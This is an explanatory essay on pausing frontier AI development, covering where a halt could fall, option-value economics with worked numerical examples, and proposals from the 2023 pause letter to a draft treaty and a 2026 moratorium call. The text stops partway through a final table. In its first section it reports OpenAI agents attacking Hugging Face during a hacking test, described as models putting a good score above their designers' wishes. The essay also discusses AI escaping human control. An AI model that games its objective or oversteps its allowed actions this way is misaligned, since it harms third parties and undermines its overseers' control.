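# Pausing frontier AI development to keep humanity's options open: the argument and its premises

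## What a pause on frontier AI would stop

A pause on frontier AI development, sometimes called a moratorium, is a temporary halt to a specified part of the work of building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Public calls for a pause grew in 2023, with an open letter asking for a six-month halt, and by 2026 they also came from inside the industry. In July of that year, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on all frontier developers to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

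People who call for a pause often argue that while the danger is uncertain, humanity should stop or slow AI development to keep its options open, because it could recover from a delay but not from losing its future. How many options a pause would preserve depends on what it stops.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers build a frontier model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values. In pretraining, it repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, and after each round of guesses the training program adjusts the values slightly to improve later guesses. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

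Post-training turns the base model into a product. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes this limit. Post-training also produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

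The last stage is deployment, when the company opens the model to customers and runs it for them in data centres. Running a finished model is called inference. Companies often use a new model for their own research well before any customer sees it.

Every stage needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides a developer's compute among three competing uses: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods) and safety research. He cites an estimate that the compute used for machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a fourfold rise each year and roughly a millionfold rise in a decade. Developers kept paying for more because increasing compute and data, a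 practice called scaling, made models more capable with fair regularity.

Alignment, which is distinct from capability, means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Training can fail to achieve this because it rewards whatever behavior scores well, even if the developers didn't intend it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long computer tasks independently, attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the attack as an example of models' tendency to prioritize a good score over their designers' wishes. Gan, like many supporters of a pause, worries that a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control.

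### Where development can stop

Governments or companies could call a halt at any of six points, and each halt would leave a good deal running.

| Where the halt falls | What stops | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | Training of models bigger than today's strongest | Smaller training runs, research and existing products |
| All training above a compute threshold | Any run, by anyone, that exceeds a fixed amount of computation | Runs below the line, and the search for ways to get more out of them |
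| Algorithm research | The search for methods that draw more capability from the same chips | Training by known methods on ever more chips |
| Chip production | Manufacture of new AI chips | Training and research on the chips that already exist |
| Deployment | Release of new models to customers | Training, and companies' own use of unreleased models |
| AI work on its own successors | Use of AI to write code and run experiments for the next model | Research that people do themselves, and the training they set up |

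A halt on the largest training runs affects a handful of companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the 2023 letter asked for nobody to train a model larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest at the time, and left alone other AI research and products already on the market. It suggests a compute threshold as one way to draw the line, and says that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the model will be. A fixed threshold reaches further than a halt on the few biggest projects, because it binds anyone who reaches it, and more developers will reach it as chips become cheaper.

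The proxy looks weaker than it did in 2023. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. If he is right, a limit on pretraining compute alone would have allowed most of that progress. The figures need some caution because OpenAI concedes that it measured them on a small amount of text. They also show pretraining improving sharply again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

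Better methods can substitute for more chips, and outsiders may not see the progress they bring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, placed four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI models, in particular ones that Anthropic had not released. A halt on deployment would not have stopped any of this, because it was happening inside the company.

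It is harder to estimate how much a ban on AI help would slow a developer. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March 2026. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to customers. People remain central to the work, so a ban would slow it but not stop it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers a milder rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

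The AI Futures Project also proposes the bluntest measure, as a stopgap. A government would require companies to spend all of their compute on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. Companies could still produce training data and store it for later, and engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models. Safety research that needs compute would stop as well. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle with an exemption for it, because most research probably mixes safety with capability and the companies know far more about it than any inspector.

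### Pauses, slowdowns, triggers and bans

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought the technology was dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on the basic meaning of "pause". The word covers several policies with different consequences.

Strictly, a pause is a halt with an intended end, so it needs a lifting condition, something that must be true before work resumes. The condition can be a date, as in the 2023 letter, or an achievement, such as a reliable test for misaligned behaviour. Nearly everyone who proposes a pause wants the main developers to stop together because, as *Pacing the Frontier* explains, each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

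A slowdown lets frontier AI keep advancing, but more slowly. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies would devote at least 70 percent of their compute to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models stronger. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of each month spent with a model of a given capability, from step hazard, the danger of each advance to a stronger model. A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, so step hazard stays the same and state hazard accumulates for longer. A pause adds no step hazard while it lasts, but existing models stay in use, so state hazard still accumulates. In either case, the total danger falls only if people use the extra months to make models safer.

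A trigger pause begins only when a stated condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme for frontier developers to pause together if a test finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in one company's model. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed an if-then rule for automated AI research that would redirect work more than halt it. Analysts would set thresholds for the riskiest activities, and incentives would encourage a company that crossed one to shift chips and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

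A pause can become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should, if nobody can meet the condition for lifting it.

### What a month amounts to

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes half the time. That length has doubled about every four months, so one month adds roughly 19 percent to it and six months nearly triple it. The tasks are well-defined and can be graded by machine, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds much slower growth in OpenAI's data on real research work. METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found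 most informative, and OpenAI saw only a small speed-up on a similar measure, as Mother Jones reported.

### The claim and its four premises

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. The claim that pausing frontier AI development preserves option value has four premises.

1. A catastrophe from advanced AI, such as a permanent loss of human control over it, would be irreversible.
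2. Delay is not irreversible, because people can still have after a pause what they put off during it.
3. Time makes AI safer, because researchers can use it to learn how to align, test and contain stronger models.
4. Democratic deliberation needs time, because voters and legislatures cannot decide what they want from advanced AI as fast as companies can build it.

The first two premises support the asymmetry between stopping and continuing, and the other two explain how the time gained could be used. Supporters of restraint do not all rely on these premises equally. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports society being able to hold AI development back when safety requires it, but accepts that further learning could tip the balance against particular ways of doing so. One premise can also fail while another holds. A pause might give legislatures the months they need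 but teach safety researchers very little, if the worst dangers appear only in models stronger than any that exist.

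## When waiting has option value

In the 1970s, economists studying the development of wild land worked out when it is worthwhile to postpone an irreversible step. Their theory makes the claim about keeping options open precise, and it shows that an irreversible loss is only one of the conditions for waiting.

### From forests to factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop land if development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much the undeveloped land will be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Analysts at the time commonly replaced an uncertain future benefit with its average and treated that average as certain. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the decision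 maker is indifferent to risk.

The simplest model, described in Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), has two periods. In the first, a government either develops a tract of land permanently or leaves it alone. At the start of the second, it learns how much the land is worth developed and wild. It can use this information to choose between development and preservation only if it left the land alone in the first period.

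Let D be the second-period value of developed land, W the value of wild land, and E the average over all the possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. A government that waits and learns can expect E[max(D, W)], the average of the better choice in each case. A government that waits but learns nothing has to make one choice for all cases, so it can expect only max(E[D], E[W]), the better of the two averages. The option value is the difference:

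Option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

The option value of waiting is the gain from waiting and learning over waiting without learning. It can't be negative, because choosing the better course in each case does at least as well on average as choosing one course for all cases. Economists often call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept of option value that depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value is a value of information and never exceeds the value of information in the decision as a whole.

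Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They consider a firm deciding whether to put money it can't recover into a factory, without knowing what price the product will fetch. The opportunity resembles a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and the firm gives up that right when it invests. Economists call such opportunities real options. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the rule that a firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the value of the information it expects to gain.

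Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker will learn something in the meantime, and that this information has value only because the decision is still open when it arrives.

### A worked example

Suppose developers could now build an AI system far stronger than any that exists. There is a 90 percent chance that the system is safe, in which case building it is worth 100, and a 10 percent chance that it causes an irreversible catastrophe, worth −400. Not building it is worth 0. Waiting for one period subtracts 5 because the benefits arrive later. These numbers are only illustrative, not estimates for real systems.

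| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 | 50 |
| Wait, learn for certain whether the system is safe, then decide | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 | 85 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 50 − 5 | 45 |
| Never build | | 0 |

Waiting without learning has a lower expected value than building now (45 against 50), although the catastrophe is just as irreversible as before. With no new information, the developers take the same gamble later, and the delay reduces its expected value by 5. Waiting with learning is the best option because nobody builds the system in the one case in ten where it is dangerous.

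The option value is 85 − 45 = 40. The net benefit of waiting over building now is 85 − 50 = 35. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, criticised the economist A. Myrick Freeman for confusing these two quantities. Option value is never negative, but the net benefit of waiting can be. If waiting cost 60 instead of 5, the option value would still be 40, but waiting and learning would be worth only 30, so the developers should build now. Arrow and Fisher made the same point in 1974. They wrote that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

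Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of the option to postpone as how much more the best plan is worth when it allows waiting and learning than when it does not, which is 35 here. In this example, the environmental economists' measure differs from theirs by 5, the amount lost by waiting, because developers who expected to learn nothing would build at once. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but they are equal only when waiting would be at least as good as building even without any news.

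Fisher and Hanemann also warn against estimating option value as a separate benefit and adding it to the others. Option value is a correction to an analysis that ignores learning, so someone who has already counted the catastrophes that a pause would reveal and prevent would count the same benefit twice by adding option value.

The value of learning depends on how uncertain people are to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building now is worth 100 − 500p, and waiting and learning is worth 95 − 100p. Waiting beats building now once p exceeds 1.25 percent. Above 20 percent, never building also beats building now, but waiting and learning beats both until p reaches 95 percent. The option value peaks at 80 when p is 20 percent, where building now and never building are worth the same. People who are nearly certain of either safety or catastrophe have little reason to pause to learn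 more.

### What happens when a premise fails

The first premise of the option-value claim, that a catastrophe would be irreversible, affects how large the loss from a mistake would be. Suppose that developers could undo a bad launch at a total loss of 20. Building now would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, more than the 85 from waiting and learning, so they would do better to launch and withdraw if they discovered a problem. Waiting is better only if the loss exceeds 50, which is half the gain from a safe launch. A mistake therefore doesn't have to be permanent to justify waiting. A critic who shows that people could recover from some AI disasters still has to show that the total loss would be small enough to favor building now.

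The second premise, that delay is reversible, matters because learning that a system is safe is worth nothing if the pause continues anyway. Suppose the pause has a probability q of never ending, leaving only the loss of 5 from waiting. Waiting and learning is then worth 90 × (1 − q) − 5, which exceeds 50 only while q is below about 39 percent. This threshold falls quickly if the original risk is lower. With a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, building now is worth 90 and waiting and learning is worth 93 if the pause is certain to end, so a 4 percent chance of a permanent pause makes waiting the worse choice.

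Real tests are also imperfect. Suppose that research during the pause detects a dangerous system with probability d and never flags a safe one as dangerous. Waiting is then worth 45 + 40d, so it is better than building now if d exceeds one in eight. A test this weak is enough only because the catastrophe is much larger than the loss from delay. False alarms raise the detection rate needed, since each one forfeits a gain of 100. If a test catches half of the dangerous systems but also flags one safe system in six, waiting is worth exactly 50, the same as building now.

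A warning helps only if someone acts on it. If developers or governments respond to a correct warning only some of the time, the value of waiting depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that they act. With a test that detects half of the dangers and raises no false alarms, they must act on more than a quarter of its warnings for waiting to be the better choice. The fourth premise, that democratic deliberation needs time, matters here partly because legislatures may need the months to create the laws and agencies that could stop a dangerous project. Deliberation may also be a form of learning. Voters who have not yet decided how much risk they will accept, or what they want advanced AI to do, may work this out by arguing, which gives them information about the value of the outcomes themselves.

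### Learning and improvement

The third premise, that time makes AI safer, combines two different gains. Research during a pause may reveal whether a system is dangerous, or it may make the system less dangerous. A better test for hidden goals helps show whether a system is dangerous without changing it. A better training method reduces the danger, even if nobody can tell afterwards whether a particular system is safe.

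Suppose that waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent, but the developers learn nothing about whether their own system is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 − 5 = 70, compared with 50 for building now. None of this gain is option value, because the developers make the same choice they would have made before, with a lower risk. Even a cut from 10 percent to just under 9 percent would make waiting better than building now.

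The whole gain of 40 from learning comes from the case in which developers cancel the project. A pause for the sake of learning therefore makes sense only if they, or a government with power over them, are prepared to cancel it. Waiting for the risk to fall is worthwhile even when everyone has already decided to build. It can also be worthwhile when mistakes are reversible. If undoing a bad launch meant a loss of only 20, waiting for the same fall in risk would be worth 89, against 88 for building now.

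The two gains overlap, so someone who argues for a pause on both grounds can't simply add them together. Learning alone adds 40 to the value of waiting, and improvement alone adds 25. If the pause both halves the risk and reveals for certain which systems are dangerous, waiting is worth 90, which is only 45 more than with neither gain. Once a system is less likely to be dangerous, there is less for a test to find.

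The speed of improvement depends on what Gan calls safety productivity, which nobody has measured. To justify waiting, the improvement must also outweigh the hazards that continue in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's models of when to deploy advanced AI centre on this comparison.

### When waiting is also irreversible

In the worked example, the delay costs a known 5, and only building can do lasting damage. Economists faced a harder problem with climate policy, because emitting greenhouse gases and reducing emissions are both partly irreversible. The gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and a power company that installs expensive filters cannot get its money back if the damage turns out to be small.

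Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that these two irreversibilities pull in opposite directions. Society may want to emit less now because it can't take the gases back, or to invest less now because it can't take the investment back. The prospect of learning more strengthens both arguments. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed this tension. Pindyck reports an earlier result of Kolstad's that faster learning calls for lower emissions today when adopting a policy involves no sunk cost, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would expect. When the cost is at least partly sunk, the effect on today's emissions is ambiguous.

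Pindyck's own model shows how strongly uncertainty can favour delaying protection. A government decides when to pay a one-off, unrecoverable cost to end emissions of a pollutant, while the damage done by each unit changes unpredictably. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the expected damage from continued emissions equals the cost of stopping them. Pindyck multiplies that threshold by a factor that grows with uncertainty. With a discount rate of 4 percent, annual volatility of 20 percent and no upward trend in the damage, his formula gives a factor of two, so the government should wait until pollution does twice as much harm as the ordinary test requires.

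Alistair and David Ulph tested whether expecting to learn more calls for stricter climate policy today. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein had given general conditions that determine whether a person who expects better information should keep more options open. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet these conditions, so Epstein's analysis can't answer the question. In the working-paper version, they adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less now if it expects to learn more about the damage. A society that will know more later can put off a costly cut until it is clearly necessary.

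Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the original principle can hold even when such conditions fail, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They found two exceptions, which they consider special. One involves benefits that rise and fall in an unusual pattern, and the other involves people who care more about a steady level of consumption than about the total over time. But they define the principle to mean that a person who expects to learn more stays closer to the most flexible choice, and it may be unclear which choice that is when acting and waiting each rule out some options.

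The same difficulty arises for a pause on frontier AI. If a pause destroys something for good, the prospect of learning can be a reason to postpone the pause until the danger is clearer. The decision then depends more on the sizes of the irreversible losses from pausing and from continuing than on the principle of keeping options open. In the worked example, when learning is certain, a pause is worthwhile if the irreversible loss it causes is below 40. A critic who puts that loss at 50 and a supporter who puts it at 5 can accept the same theory and still disagree about whether to pause.

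### Technologies of unknown danger

The land models assume that information arrives while the land stays untouched. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting any of it down. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think that people can more often learn about environmental dangers without development. Even when learning does require development, they add, a little may be enough to produce most of the information.

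AI may resemble either case. Suppose, in the worked example, that waiting teaches developers nothing, but a small trial launch would reveal for certain whether the system is safe. Suppose also that the trial delays full use by one period, a loss of 5, and that a dangerous system does only a tenth of the damage at trial scale. The trial is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 − 5 = 81, far more than launching at full scale now. If a trial of a dangerous system would cause the whole catastrophe, the trial is worth only 45, and the developers would do better to build at once or, if the risk were above 20 percent, never to build. The trial is better than launching now if a dangerous system would do less than seven-eighths of the full damage at trial scale. The disagreement between people who want to learn from limited deployment and people who want to stop first depends largely on whether a dangerous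 system would do much less damage in a small trial.

Recent economic work on AI is divided in the same way. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which many sectors could adopt a new technology while society gradually learns how harmful its misuse is. The best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. In the published version, they find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt the technology inefficiently, and a single rule for all sectors helps but generally can't correct this fully.

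Gans (2024) also asks how fast people should adopt AI, and describes Acemoglu and Lensman's result as a precautionary motive for delay. His own answer depends on how people learn about harms. When they learn by using AI in the real world, he generally favours faster adoption, because they discover harms sooner and can react. The case for faster adoption is stronger if they can reverse it. Both models describe how a technology spreads through the economy, so they apply most directly to a halt in deployment. A company that trains a stronger model and keeps it for its own research might still create the danger, while producing much less of the public experience that Gans relies on.

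*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A firm can learn by doing, as it increases the technology's scale, or by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. It can never reduce the scale, so learning by doing risks an irreversible commitment to a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a safe one. The firm needs both kinds of learning to discover some things, such as a side effect that appears only after years of widespread use.

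The firm's interests differ from society's because it may ignore part of the harm or capture an outsized share of the gains. The regulator may know less than the firm and may not know how it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology in each period that she adjusts as she learns. She sets the cap along the path she would follow if she controlled the technology herself. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it has private bad news or wants to keep its own options open, the regulator does at least as well in expectation as she would under her own plan.

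A pause is a period when the cap stays flat. The model doesn't determine whether or how long the cap should stay flat, because that depends on how fast the regulator learns and how much she would lose by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when there are finitely many possible scales, only an adaptive speed limit is both robust in this way and time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has reason to replace it with a better policy halfway through. Time consistency matters for a pause with a lifting condition, because developers who expect the government to abandon the condition have little reason to plan around it.

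The main model leaves out improvement to isolate learning, but an extension adds it. In the extension, the technology can change from bad to good over time, as institutions adapt or safety research succeeds, and the change is no faster, and may be slower, at larger scales. An adaptive speed limit remains the best policy, but waiting then has two separate benefits, learning and improvement.

The result is difficult to apply to frontier AI because the model has a single firm, so it doesn't cover a rival who ignores the cap. The regulator also has to measure scale, and training compute has become a less reliable measure of what an AI system can do. Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models learning as a stock of safety knowledge that developers build by devoting compute to it. If learning works this way, the length of a pause matters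 less than how developers use their chips during it.

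## The case for stopping now

People who want frontier AI development to stop now believe that the conditions for waiting are already met, because a catastrophe is possible, nobody can say how close it is, and a delay would do little harm by comparison. Since 2023 they have made this case in public documents that range from a short open letter to a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Nearly all of them fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about how long a halt should last and what would end it.

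### Six months

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly.

The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it appeared (Fortune, 2023) and 27,565 by early May. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Daron Acemoglu, whose later model with Lensman supports gradual adoption. Three DeepMind researchers and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. The Future of Life Institute wrote the text with advice from Bengio, Russell and others,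 and the remaining signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign. The Institute accepted that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter, so the signatures are better evidence of support for its request than for any one of its arguments.

During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write and adopt common safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The rules would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate, better aligned and easier to interpret, while developers helped policymakers build institutions for governing AI.

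The signatories ask whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and they insist that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They argue that people would give up little by waiting, because they could enjoy a long "AI summer" of benefits from the systems they already had, but they don't discuss whether a delay could do lasting harm.

The reason for a six-month pause is less clear. By the signatories' standard, developers should build powerful systems only when they have good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and stronger systems need stronger grounds. That standard has no date, and the letter does not connect it to six months. Nine days later the Institute conceded that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It mainly hoped that competing companies would stop and agree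 on how to proceed more safely. It also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. On this account, the pause would have given the companies time to reach an agreement, and any gain in safety would have come later.

### No laboratory paused

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) records what the letter's organisers and signatories thought that September. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complained that AI companies admitted the dangers and the possible need for a pause but would not say when or how a slowdown might happen. He wanted governments to have the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development, and said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The Institute now wanted a register of large accumulations of compute, and licences that developers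 could get only by proving their systems safe.

Other signatories judged the six months differently. Bengio praised lawmakers for their openness. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw plenty of talk and no new laws, and said nobody had found a way to stop language models making things up or to guarantee that they would behave ethically. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Institute, said he had backed the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. By that test the letter succeeded, even though no laboratory stopped.

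A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". He welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's safety summit and the European Union's AI Act. But he concluded that the leading developers were committed above all to speed, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them. He also argued that a delay would sacrifice little, because people could get better healthcare and new science from narrower, controllable systems and had no reason to think that vastly more powerful ones were necessary.

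Nobody tried the six-month pause, so nobody knows whether the laboratories could have agreed on safety rules in that time. Marcus's list of unsolved problems shows only that six months of ordinary research was not enough, and a pause would have moved more people on to those problems. There is clearer evidence about voluntary appeals, since tens of thousands of signatures didn't persuade a single competitor to stop. Most later proposals for a halt rely on governments. By September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations were calling for restraint, but Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) asked for practical solutions, not just support for slowing down.

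### Until people know how to build it safely

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a halt, with no set end date, on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable values in the network), if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its capabilities were likely to exceed GPT-4's. The last test could catch progress from better methods, which a limit on compute alone would miss. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

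PauseAI urges individual countries, especially the United States, to act immediately. It doesn't expect any of them to give up a competitive advantage for long while others continue, so it also calls for a treaty among all members of the United Nations. Under the treaty, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models.

PauseAI accepts that its pause might never end. It says alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. It thinks even a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, would need strong democratic control because it would be too powerful for one company or country to hold. A revised proposal, PauseAI (2025), calls the pause "temporary" and keeps the same condition for lifting it. It replaces the comparison with GPT-4, then nearly two years old,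 with a reference to "the most powerful general AI systems".

### A treaty of unlimited duration

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, go further. The companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty is presented as an illustration, and many of its numbers are described as guesses.

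The treaty defines artificial superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and forbids states to develop it or allow anyone else to. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, the treaty also bans steps on the way:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, or a post-training run of more than 10²³.
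- States must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, including runs by companies on their territory, and a new international agency can refuse them.
- States must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors.
- The agency may ban research into better training methods, better AI chips or approaches to AI other than machine learning.

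As a last resort, a state could destroy another's AI hardware by military force, even if the other state had never signed.

The treaty would last indefinitely. Its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which leaves room for an end, but no article specifies what would have to change. The agency's fifteen-member council could raise the training limits by majority vote and grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology by a two-thirds vote. Any one party could block a change to the treaty's purposes. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack its AI projects afterwards.

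The drafters explicitly reject a gentler policy of letting research continue while governments prepare the means to stop it later. They think the situation is already out of hand and are "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late". Option value plays little part in their case for stopping, because they don't expect to learn enough in time to make a better choice.

Other work from MIRI gives time a larger role. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) lists the need for time to develop safe AI practices among the motives for a treaty. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues also proposes a condition for lifting restrictions, which is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.

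### Consensus, consent and new laws

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it, as Turning Point USA, a conservative activist group, describes the text. More than 800 people had signed when it appeared, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The signatories warned of mass unemployment, loss of freedom and of human control, and possibly extinction.

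Bengio, Russell and Wozniak, who had signed in 2023, signed again. In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Russell says the statement is a demand for adequate safety, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". People Matters reported that Aguirre hoped to widen the debate and encourage international cooperation, perhaps like nuclear weapons treaties. He described the statement as "social permission for people to talk about it".

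Existing products and much ordinary AI research could continue under the statement. It is less clear which projects would have to stop, because a company may approach superintelligence through a series of models that each fall short of it. The MIRI treaty deals with this by presuming that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026 in a joint statement from more than 60 civil society organisations and experts (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement. The signatories work on digital rights, labour, racial justice, the environment and related causes. They want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling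 frontier AI, which they define by its potential for severe or widespread harm, and investors to stop financing it. Several of the harms they describe are already happening, including fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. They mention the existential threat in one sentence, as a warning from experts. They object mainly to a handful of private companies deciding how much danger the public must accept.

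They set five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, and certification requires effective ways to contain a model and shut it down.
2. Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents, failed tests and corrective action.
3. Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for firms and executives.
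4. Governments prohibit systems that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Under the fourth condition, ordinary frontier development could resume after the moratorium, but a ban on uncontrollable systems would remain.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Lifting condition | Premises it argues from |
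|---|---|---|---|---|
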